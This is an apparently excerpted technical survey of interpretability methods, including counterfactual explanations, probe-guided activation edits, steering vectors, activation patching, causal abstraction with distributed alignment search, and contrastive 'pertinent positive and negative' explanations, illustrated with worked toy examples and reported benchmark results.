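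Subtracting the projection C(h) from h is the smallest change that makes the two classes' logits equal. Here it gives (0, 3) and logits of 3 and 3. Any further step in the same direction makes the model predict the foil. The projection is not itself a counterfactual, because the model still predicts the fact from it. But it shows that, at the last layer, the search of Wachter and colleagues has an exact solution for two classes, which needs no optimiser or outside model.

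To find out which features of the input matter for the contrast, Jacovi and colleagues remove a feature and measure how much the model's preference for the fact falls:

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

where p stands for the probabilities before the removal and q for those after it. Each fraction depends only on the logit gap. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and if removing a feature shrinks the gap to 1, the fraction falls to 0.73 and δ is 0.22. Because the projection preserves the gap, it has no effect on δ. The measure is contrastive because it names a foil, much as the logit difference does in activation patching.

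One study applied a contrastive method to a language model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. To remove gender information, the study erased the directions in the last layer that a linear classifier could use to predict gender. This had the largest effect on the choice of paralegal over attorney (δ = 0.80), followed by professor over teacher (δ = 0.23). In the data, 9% of paralegals are men, compared with 62% of attorneys. A method that explained only why the model chose paralegal, without specifying an alternative, would mix this contrast with 25 others in which gender may hardly matter.

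The choice of foil made a similar difference in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing the information that the two sentences share their words weakened the model's preference for "follows" over "neutral" by 0.43, but its preference for "follows" over "contradicts" by only 0.006.

The restriction to the last layer is serious because the model has done most of its computation by then. u can show which features the output layer weighs, but not how earlier layers produced them. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may have mattered earlier even if removing it at the last layer changes nothing.

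### Moving a representation across a concept boundary

Editing earlier layers requires another way to find directions with a known meaning. Researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is inside a relative clause, from the model's activations. A probe is a second model too, but it only determines where to make the edit, and the explained model still computes the consequences.

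*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) studies sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb should be "is", because it is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and agrees with "skater". A model that wrongly treated the verb as inside the clause should make it agree with "officers" and predict "are".

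Their method, AlterRep, trains a series of linear probes for "inside a relative clause", each at right angles to the ones before. This gives eight unit directions w. It splits the activation h into h_N, the part at right angles to all eight, and its components along each w. The counterfactual activation for "inside" is

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

The absolute value makes every component positive, so all the probes now classify the activation as "inside". With α = 1, each component on the wrong side of its boundary moves to its mirror image across it. Ravfogel and colleagues use α = 4, so a component of −0.5 becomes +2. Replacing the plus sign before α with a minus gives the activation for "outside".

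They applied this to BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words. In layer 7 of 12, the edit towards "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb by 14 percentage points, the largest effect in any layer. Edits along random directions had only very small effects, which didn't fit the predictions. The edit had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both plural, as expected, since the clause boundary should then make no difference to the verb. The probes could read the clause boundary accurately in every layer, but only edits in the middle layers changed the verb as grammar predicts. So a probe can find information that the later layers don't use, at least for this task.

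Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, allow probes of any shape. Their probe f_p predicts the structure of a sentence from the model's embeddings z, and they adjust z by gradient steps until the probe predicts a different structure s:

z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f_p(z′), s)

where L is the probe's loss, η is the step size and z′ starts at z. For example, "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" allows "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if the dog's fall is a separate event. Moving the embeddings towards the first structure made plural verbs significantly more likely in layers 6 to 14, among others, of a larger BERT model. This worked with probes that predict how far apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, but not with probes that predict how deep each word is.

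The update looks like an adversarial attack, and Tucker and colleagues respond that they only move the model between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence. A better reply is that the search never uses the model's output. Wachter and colleagues optimise the output directly, so a change in output is expected. Here the search optimises the probe's prediction, and the experiment tests whether the model's answer also changes. If the search had only found an adversarial example for the probe, there would be little reason to expect the model's verbs to follow the rules of English. The same argument applies to AlterRep.

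Negative results are harder to interpret. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, Tucker and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects, and they suggest that the model may not use syntax. But a model can store the same information in more than one place. If the probe uses one copy and the later layers use another, the edit changes the probe's prediction but not the model's output. A follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), addresses this with *dropout probes*, which are trained with a random part of the embedding missing each time. This encourages the probe to rely on every copy, so an edit guided by it should change whichever copy the model uses.

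### Searching over named concepts

In the probe-based edits, the researcher names one concept and tests whether it matters. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a model's mistake and search a list of concepts for the ones that would correct it. If a classifier mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, for example, they might find that adding stripes would fix the error.

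They collected about 170 concepts, such as stripes, snow and blurriness, and learned a direction for each from 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. Let h be the activation in the second-to-last layer, g the rest of the network, cᵢ the direction for concept i and y′ the correct label. They look for the weights wᵢ that minimise

ℓ(g(h + Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ), y′) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

The first term corrects the label, and the other two keep the weights small and mostly zero. This is again the objective of Wachter and colleagues, with distance measured in amounts of each concept. Limits on each weight keep the search from adding a concept the image already has, or more of a concept than any training image showed.

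To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers with a planted flaw. For example, one was trained on images of dogs only in snow, and so failed to recognise dogs elsewhere. The method ranked the planted concept in its top three for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 73% for an earlier method, CoCoX. For a classifier without the flaw, the figure was 4%, which is good evidence that the rankings depend on the classifier and not just on the images. Trying each concept on its own scored 91%, so most of the success comes from having good concept directions, and the joint search adds a little.

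However, the list always included the planted concept, which makes the test easier than real debugging. When Abid and colleagues removed that concept from the list, the method returned related concepts or ones that often occur alongside it. These may still be useful hints, but a reader who doesn't know that the true concept is missing could easily mistake them for the explanation. A list of 170 names is at least easier to inspect than everything a generator can produce.

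### The smallest shift from one group to another

The edits so far differ from one activation to the next. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, ask for a single rule that turns activations of one kind, such as those from toxic text, into activations of another kind. They consider affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector, and require that the average of the changed group equal the average of the target group. Among these maps, the one with the smallest average squared change is

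h′ = h + μ_target − μ_source

where each μ is the average activation of its group. The reason is short. The average squared change can't be less than the squared length of the average change, which the requirement fixes, and adding the same vector to every activation attains this minimum. Researchers already used such *steering vectors* to influence language models, and the result justifies the habit.

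Singh and colleagues also derive the smallest affine change that matches the spread of the two groups as well as their averages. Suppose a one-dimensional source group has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target group has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The plain shift moves an activation of 3 to 6. The second map moves it to 7, because it also doubles the activation's distance from the average.

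They applied both maps to the last hidden layer of GPT-2 large while it generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The toxicity score of each prompt's worst continuation averaged 0.39 without any edit, 0.33 with the shift and 0.29 with the second map. The edits made the text somewhat less fluent. Several methods that need extra training or gradients reduced toxicity further, the best to 0.21.

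In another experiment, Singh and colleagues applied the second map to BERT representations, then trained a new classifier to recognise people's professions from them. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.155 to 0.093. Because the classifier was trained after the edit, this result concerns what information the edited activations make available, not what an existing classifier used.

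"Smallest" also has a different meaning here than in a counterfactual explanation. Every activation in the group gets the same shift, even if a much smaller change would have moved it across the boundary. The shift describes how the two groups differ on average, but explaining a loan decision or a misclassified zebra requires an answer about a single case. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) returns to single cases by decoding changed representations into text.

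Researchers continue to use and extend these edits. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on models that control robots, cites 2026 work that replaces the single added vector with operators on a whole subspace or with learned maps between distributions. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) uses probes to edit a route-planning network's representation of its future moves. The reported change was 15% as long as the original vector at the weakest setting listed and about 50% at the strongest. The strongest edit is hard to call small, although the edited vector still pointed in much the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.90).

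## The case for taking counterfactual activations from a real run

Researchers who patch activations usually want to know which part of a network carries the difference between two inputs. For this, they think the replacement activation should come from running the network on a real input rather than from optimising it to change the output.

Suppose a toy network's score for "he" over "she" is a + b, where a and b are hidden units. For the king sentence a is 2, for the queen sentence a is −2, and b is 1 for both, so the scores are 3 and −1. The smallest change that makes the queen score positive raises a and b by just over 0.5 each, so a counterfactual search gives the two units equal credit. But copying a from the king run raises the queen score from −1 to 3, while copying b leaves it unchanged. The output is equally sensitive to both units, but only a differs between the two sentences.

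As with the probe-guided edits, nobody chose the copied value for its effect on the output, so a change in the output is informative. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), cites several studies that defend patching by arguing that it only sets components to values they would "actually realize".

### Components as mediators

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a treatment has its effect. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the *mediator*. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) treats a language model's neurons and attention heads as mediators between its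 input and its output.

They studied gender bias, which they measured as the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the more stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For any component, they then split this into two parts:

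- For the indirect effect, they keep the nurse sentence but set the component to its value from the man sentence.
- For the direct effect, they use the man sentence but hold the component at its value from the nurse sentence.

Measuring the indirect effect means patching activations from the man sentence into a run on the nurse sentence. Because the network can run on both sentences, one can compute these effects for each case, whereas a medical trial cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

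Vig and colleagues studied attention heads using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, patching the attention weights of 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as patching all 144. The first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5, and a randomly initialised network showed no such concentration. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect. The heads seem to work largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect.

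### Testing a hypothesised variable

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory for testing what a component represents. A researcher writes a simple algorithm that might describe the network, matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

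Geiger and colleagues call the basic experiment an *interchange intervention*: running a model on a base input while fixing some variables at the values those variables take on a source input. In the 2023 preprint, they proposed using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. In the later journal version, they use "activation patch" for any intervention on a hidden vector, including noise and zeroing, and keep "interchange intervention" for values from a source input.

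Their main example is a network that receives four shapes and must say whether the first pair and the second pair have the same relation. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes Y₁ (do the first two shapes match?), then Y₂ (do the last two match?), and answers "true" if Y₁ and Y₂ agree. To test whether a group of neurons plays the role of Y₂, one proceeds as follows:

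1. The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the answer is "false".
2. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Y₁ is false and Y₂ is true, so the answer is again "false".
3. In the algorithm, one keeps the base input but sets Y₂ to its source value. Y₁ and Y₂ are now both true, so the algorithm predicts "true".
4. In the network, one copies the candidate neurons from the source run into the base run, and checks whether the network also answers "true".

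This is a demanding test because the network outputs "false" on both original inputs. If the neurons encoded only the final answer for the source input, the patched network would still output "false".

With three shapes there are 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to implement this algorithm, and the two agree in every case. For a trained network, the accuracy measures how closely the algorithm approximates the network. When the answer is either true or false, an accuracy of 50% can be no better than guessing.

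The theory also gives a more principled reason for using real runs. To find out what a pattern of neural activity means in terms of the algorithm, we run the algorithm on an input that produces that pattern in the network and read off the variable's value. An activation that no input produces has no such meaning, so we can't use the hypothesis to predict its effect. If an optimised activation flips the output, we might still learn nothing about whether the network computes Y₂.

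The hypothesis also predicts that if two inputs have the same value of Y₂, exchanging the activations of the neurons for Y₂ should leave the answer unchanged. *Causal scrubbing*, a method that Geiger and colleagues discuss, applies this idea to the whole network. It replaces the activations that are relevant under the hypothesis with ones from inputs that are equivalent under it, replaces the rest with activations from random inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

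### What to put in the activation's place

Researchers have also replaced activations with zeros, averages over many inputs, and noisy versions of the originals. These replacements can give very different results. For example, suppose a unit has the value 11 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 9 when it is plural, and the model's score for "is" over "are" is that value minus 10. The table shows how each replacement changes the score for a singular sentence, which is normally +1.

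| Replacement | New value of the unit | Score for "is" over "are" | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from a matched plural sentence | 9 | −1 | The unit carries the difference between singular and plural |
| Mean over both kinds of sentence | 10 | 0 | The model needs the unit to tell the two apart |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | The model depends on the unit, but the strong push towards "are" is misleading |
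| Original value plus random noise | 14 or 8, for example | +4 or −2 | The output is sensitive to the unit |

In this example, only the matched sentence gives a value that the unit ever has. Whether that matters depends on how the later layers handle unusual values. The other replacements are types of *ablation*, which removes information instead of exchanging it. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can help determine whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

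Zhang and Nanda compared word swaps with noise as ways to corrupt a run, and found that the choice can matter a lot. They varied the corrupted run, not the value patched into it. Noise gave higher peaks on factual recall. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, swaps produced effects up to four times more concentrated for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Because the difference depends on the task, scaling down the results from noise can't correct for its use.

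The choice between word swaps and noise also changed which components seemed important. In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. Logit difference showed five helpful attention heads with word swaps and five with noise, but only three were in both sets. It also showed three heads that seemed to hurt with noise, and none with swaps. The heads found with swaps agreed better with earlier, more detailed studies of the same task.

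Another task helps to explain the disagreement. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had found *name mover* heads, which copy a name to the output. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the attention moved to "John", the new correct answer. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other.

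They then restored the clean values of some earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers do. This fully repaired the output after a swap (a recovered effect of 1.04) but only half repaired it after noise (0.49). The noise apparently disrupted more than the information they meant to remove. This result is good evidence against using noise by default, though only for small, older models.

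### Fixing the comparison in advance

If the choice of counterfactual matters this much, methods tested on different counterfactuals are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues therefore assign fixed counterfactual inputs to every example in their benchmark. They stress that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task, as Heimersheim and Nanda do when discussing the Merkel and Biden sentences.

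Part of the benchmark tests methods for finding *circuits*, the sets of connections that a model relies on for a task. Each method ranks the connections by importance. Mueller and colleagues then keep the top-ranked ones, patch counterfactual values into the rest, and measure how far the model's behaviour departs from normal over a range of circuit sizes. Zero is the best score. They ran one ranking method, edge attribution patching (which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch), with three kinds of replacement value. On the task with names in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means, and 0.30 with a vector optimised to do as little harm as possible. On the more recent Qwen-2.5, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 in the same order.

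This comparison gives matched prompts an advantage because the scoring also uses counterfactual patches, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the result for that reason. They ran a fairer test on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, measuring how well each ranking separates the true connections from the others, where 1 is a perfect score. The same method scored 0.73 with counterfactual values, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with the optimised vector. Another method scored 0.81 with counterfactual values, but they don't report its score with any other replacement. So the benchmark makes comparisons between methods more consistent, but it doesn't show that matched prompts find the true circuit more reliably.

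The other part of the benchmark tests hypothesised variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. The base input is 17 + 25, where the units add to 12, so there is a 1 to carry. The source input is 30 + 47, with nothing to carry. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying only the activations at that location from the source run into the base run should make the model answer 32. As in the example with shapes, neither input produces this answer by itself (they give 42 and 77).

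A matched pair can also separate two variables that usually go together. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options labelled A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. In the source question, the options are labelled W, X, Y and Z, and the second is correct. After patching, the model should say "B" if the patch carries the answer's position and "X" if it carries the answer's label.

### Learning where to patch

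So far, the researcher has had to guess which neurons to copy. But a network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also takes part in representing other things. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a new set of axes in which the variable has coordinates of its own. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and record the hidden vector h at the same place in both runs.
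2. Rotate both vectors by multiplying them by Qᵀ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles).
3. Replace a chosen set of the base vector's rotated coordinates with those from the source.
4. Multiply the result by Q to rotate it back, put it into the base run, and let the later layers compute the output.
5. Compare this output with what the algorithm predicts for the same exchange, and adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy between them.

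If R contains the columns of Q for the chosen coordinates, steps 2 to 4 amount to

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the variable of interest is their sum, while their difference represents something else. The base vector is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source vector is (2, 4), with a sum of 6 and a difference of −2. Copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives (2, 1), and copying the second gives (3, 4). Either copy changes both the sum and the difference. A 45-degree rotation makes the sum and the difference separate axes, up to scale. Replacing only the base's sum with the source's then gives (4, 2), which has a sum of 6 and keeps the base's difference of 2.

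In DAS, the researcher chooses the number of coordinates beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which learns this number by gradient descent along with the rotation.

DAS uses optimisation only to find the subspace to patch, and the source run supplies the value. The target is also stricter than in a counterfactual search, because one rotation has to work for all the training pairs, including those for which the algorithm predicts no change. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. The freedom to choose the subspace can still produce misleading successes.

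Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about what a subspace represents. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments for two variables: whether two objects are equal and whether one word entails another. Further analysis showed that the entailment representation decomposed into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation did not.

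In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, DAS was the best method overall for locating variables, but not in every case. On grade-school science questions, its accuracy for the position of the answer averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma-2 and 74% across those of Llama-3.1, compared with 63% and 69% for selecting individual neurons. For the carried 1, DAS reached 65% in the best layer of Llama-3.1 but only 35% in Gemma-2, where selecting neurons reached 43%. A low score is hard to interpret because the model may not carry a 1 at all, or it may store the carry somewhere DAS was not applied.

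### What the researcher has to supply

These experiments need matched inputs, which people mostly write by hand. The two inputs usually need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions for their study of neurons, and left out any profession that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when no matched input exists. Mueller and colleagues allow the position to vary with the input, since the correct option in a multiple-choice question can appear in different places, but they still chose the candidate positions by hand for most tasks.

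They also leave out examples that the model gets wrong when they test hypothesised variables. This makes sense for testing how a model succeeds at a task, but it excludes cases like the misclassified zebra, where people may most want an explanation. A counterfactual search can start from any single decision, without a second, matched input.

Finally, the result holds only for the chosen contrast. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the sentence about the book and patched with logit difference as the metric, they found only one of the three name movers, but three of the four earlier heads that control them. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, they found all three name movers and none of the earlier heads. Both experiments used the same model, task and metric, so a researcher who ran only one would have missed a large part of the circuit.

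## Present and absent features: sufficiency and necessity in the two traditions

A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues use this example in *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) to argue that an explanation should mention what is absent as well as what is present. The cough, cold and fever fit both diseases, so the diagnosis depends on the missing symptoms. In medicine and criminology, evidence whose presence supports a conclusion is called a *pertinent positive*, and evidence whose absence supports it is called a *pertinent negative*.

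Researchers who patch activations ask a similar pair of questions. Denoising tests which activations are sufficient to restore an output, and noising tests which are necessary to maintain it. The two pairs differ, however, on absent features.

### The contrastive explanations method

Dhurandhar and colleagues find both sets of features by optimisation, using their contrastive explanations method (CEM). Their main example uses handwritten digits on a black background, where a pixel value of zero means no ink. For an image of a 3, the pertinent positive is a small set of inked pixels that the network still classifies as a 3 when everything else is black. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal stroke at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5.

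Let x₀ be the original image, t the class the network gives it, and Pred(x)ᵢ the network's score for class i. To find a pertinent negative, CEM looks for the addition δ that minimises

c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

where

f_neg(δ) = max{ Pred(x₀ + δ)_t − max_{i≠t} Pred(x₀ + δ)ᵢ , −κ }

The function f_neg is a hinge loss. It is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once that other class leads by the margin κ. Suppose κ is 1 and the network scores the original image 7 for "3" and 4 for "5", the next-highest class, so the loss is 3. If adding a stroke changes the scores to 5 and 7, the difference is −2 but the loss is −1, so a heavier stroke would not reduce the loss further.

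The next two terms form an *elastic net*. The sum of absolute values leaves most pixels unchanged, and the sum of squares discourages large changes to any one pixel. In the last term, AE(x) is an autoencoder's reconstruction of x. An autoencoder reconstructs natural images well and unnatural ones badly, so the term penalises additions that make the image look unnatural.

For a pertinent positive, δ stands for the part of the image that remains, and the network sees only this part. CEM minimises

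c · f_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

where

f_pos(δ) = max{ max_{i≠t} Pred(δ)ᵢ − Pred(δ)_t , −κ }

The loss is now lowest when the original class leads by at least κ.

A pertinent positive may only delete ink from the original, and a pertinent negative may only add it. CEM enforces this by moving δ back into the allowed range after every step. Dhurandhar and colleagues say this rule distinguishes CEM from adversarial attacks, which add and delete at the same time.

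Since f_neg accepts any class other than t, the search also chooses the foil. Dhurandhar and colleagues applied CEM to a network that rates company invoices as low, medium or high risk. For one medium-risk invoice, the search found that high risk was closer than low risk. The pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. This is a reasonable answer to "why not high risk?", but it doesn't explain why the invoice wasn't low risk.

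They left out the autoencoder for the invoices because they thought every allowed combination of feature values was reasonable. They also left it out for a set of brain scans, used to classify people as autistic or not, because they had too little data to train a good one. They had scans of only 293 people, each described by a 200 by 200 table of correlations between brain regions.

In the digit experiments, CEM without the autoencoder gave a small part of the tail as the pertinent positive for one 2. With the autoencoder, it kept a thicker tail and more of the curve. The larger set is easier to recognise as part of a 2, but the smaller set was enough for the network to classify the image as a 2. The autoencoder therefore made the explanation more plausible but less minimal.

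They checked that the network kept the same class when given each pertinent positive by itself, and changed it when the pertinent negative was added to the original. Both held in 100% of cases on all three datasets. But CEM searches for exactly these outcomes, so this result shows that the optimiser works, not that the explanations are good. Experts who reviewed 45 invoices accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. They were judging whether the reasons made sense for the invoice, not whether the network used them, so their approval is evidence of plausibility.

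### Adding something to a colour photograph

Adding a feature is easy to define when black pixels mean "no signal", but no pixel value clearly plays that role in a colour photograph. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, object that the background can be any colour. If the background is brighter than the object, raising the object's pixel values towards those of the background makes the object disappear, even though the earlier definition counts this as adding something.

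Their method, CEM-MAF, defines addition in terms of attributes that people recognise. For photographs of faces, they train a classifier for each of several attributes, such as black hair or high cheekbones. Each classifier gives a function gᵢ whose value is high when the attribute is present. Adding something to an image means raising some of these values without lowering any. To keep the result realistic, they search over the latent code z of a generator G, as REVISE does. If z₀ is the code of the original and f gives the class scores, the pertinent negative minimises

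γ Σᵢ max{ gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(G(z)), 0 } + β‖g(G(z))‖₁ − c · min{ max_{i≠t} f(G(z))ᵢ − f(G(z))_t , κ } + η‖x₀ − G(z)‖₂² + ν‖z₀ − z‖₂²

The first term penalises any attribute that gets weaker, and the second keeps the total amount of attributes low, so that few get stronger. The third is CEM's hinge loss with its sign reversed. The last two keep the new image close to the original in pixels and in latent space.

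Pertinent positives can be found without a generator. Luss and colleagues divide the photograph into patches, hide some of them, and look for the fewest visible patches that keep the predicted class. They add a penalty for any attribute that becomes stronger when patches are hidden.

CEM forbids deletions with a hard constraint, whereas CEM-MAF only penalises them, and only when one of its attribute functions can measure them. If the classifier relies on skin texture and no attribute function covers it, the search can smooth the skin without incurring a deletion penalty.

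Luss and colleagues had no named attributes for skin lesions, so they used interpretable latent dimensions of a VAE, such as one running from dark to light. They then had to choose which direction counted as adding a feature, since nothing in the classifier determines whether a lighter lesion has gained lightness or lost darkness.

### Pertinent negatives as counterfactuals

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, argue that finding a pertinent negative is the same problem as finding a counterfactual. They describe a pertinent negative as the smallest δ, measured by the sum of absolute changes, for which the classifier h gives

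h(x₀ + δ) = y′

where y′ is a chosen foil. Writing x′ for x₀ + δ turns this into a search for the closest x′ with the label y′, which is a counterfactual explanation. One can therefore reuse the existing methods for counterfactuals, some of which come with guarantees for simple classifiers.

The argument works because Artelt and Hammer drop the rule that a pertinent negative may only add features. With an unrestricted δ, one can turn a 9 into a 4 by erasing the line that closes the top. This change is a counterfactual but not a pertinent negative in the sense of Dhurandhar and colleagues. If we keep the rule, every pertinent negative is a counterfactual, but not the other way round. Artelt and Hammer also fix the foil in advance, which avoids the problem with the medium-risk invoice.

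Pertinent positives don't reduce to counterfactuals in this way, because the prediction stays the same. Artelt and Hammer find them in two steps. Suppose a classifier approves a loan when 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and the applicant has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. They first find the smallest values that keep the approval, which gives (1, 0). So x₁ is enough by itself, but its value has shrunk from the applicant's 3 to 1. They then hold x₂ at 0 and move x₁ as close to its original value as possible, which gives (3, 0).

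### The same questions about activations

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising shows which activations are *sufficient to restore* a behaviour, while noising shows which are *necessary to maintain* it. They stress that neither result implies the other.

A pertinent positive is close to a denoising experiment on the input. The black image corresponds to the corrupted run, and CEM searches for the fewest pixels of the original that restore the class. A pertinent negative resembles noising, since both start from the original and look for a change that breaks the prediction, but a pertinent negative can only add something, while noising can also remove something.

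To see what this difference does, take a toy unit that fires if

h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ ≥ 1

In the clean run, the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (1, 1, 0), so the sum is 2 and the unit fires. The absence of h₃ matters, because if h₃ were 1 the sum would be 0. The table shows what would happen if we patched one value at a time, using three different source runs for the noising patches. Each source run also serves as the corrupted run for denoising.

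| Other run | Restoring one clean value (denoising) | Inserting one value from the other run (noising) | Does h₃ show up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | h₁ alone or h₂ alone makes the unit fire | No single patch stops it | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | No single patch makes it fire | h₃ alone stops it | Only in noising |
| (1, 1, 1) | h₃ alone makes it fire | h₃ alone stops it | In both |

With (0, 0, 0) as the source, h₃ has the same value in both runs, so patching can't reveal its effect, just as it can't reveal the effect of royalty in the king and queen sentences. Patching combinations of values wouldn't help. A researcher who used only this source would conclude that the unit depends on h₁ and h₂. So patching can find an absent feature only if the source run contains it.

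A search for a pertinent negative does not have this limitation. If it can raise any of the three values, it finds that raising h₃ to just over 0.5 stops the unit. However, it doesn't show whether any real input raises h₃.

In the last row, restoring the clean value of h₃ means changing it from 1 to 0, so the patch restores the output by removing a feature. A pertinent positive cannot do this, because it consists of features that are present.

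The depth of the restored activations also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". If the corrupted run uses random words, restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already contains the result of everything before it. Noising finds both words as well as the head and the neuron. A pertinent positive for the input would also need both words. The smallest set of activations that restores an output can therefore be very small just because it comes late in the network, and it may reveal little about how the model produced the output.

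### AND and OR circuits

In Heimersheim and Nanda's simplest example, a component C is active only if A and B both are. Denoising restores one component at a time in a corrupted run, and it finds neither A nor B because the other is still corrupted. Noising corrupts one component at a time in a clean run, and it finds both because corrupting either switches C off. If C needs only one of them, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. When the other run is (0, 0, 0), the toy unit is an OR circuit of h₁ and h₂, and raising its threshold from 1 to 2 would make it an AND circuit.

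Research that uses formal logic to explain classifiers has a general result about this reversal. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever the other features' values are, and *breaking* if changing their values can alter the prediction. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature would make it lose this property. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that each minimal sufficient set is a *minimal hitting set* of the minimal breaking sets, which means that it shares at least one feature with each of them and contains no feature it doesn't need for this. Each minimal breaking set is likewise a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient sets. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on diagnosing faults.

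For an OR circuit with both inputs on, the sufficient sets are {A} and {B}. A breaking set must share a feature with each sufficient set, so the only one is {A, B}. For an AND circuit, the only sufficient set is {A, B}, and the breaking sets are {A} and {B}. Patching one component at a time can only find single-component sets, which is why denoising works for OR circuits and noising for AND circuits.

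For the toy unit, if each value can be 0 or 1, the breaking sets are {h₃} and {h₁, h₂}, and the sufficient sets are {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₃}. Both sufficient sets include h₃, so the unit is guaranteed to fire only if h₃ is absent. Patching combinations of values gives the same sets when the other run is (0, 0, 1). When it is (0, 0, 0), h₁ alone appears sufficient, but it is sufficient only while h₃ stays at 0. Pertinent positives have the same weakness, because CEM tests them only against a blank background.

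Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit *patching-robust* if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every patch to the other components that an input from a continuous region could produce. They check this with software that proves properties of neural networks, on vision models that are standard test cases for such software. This is much stronger than testing against one source run, but the computation required makes it hard to apply to large language models.

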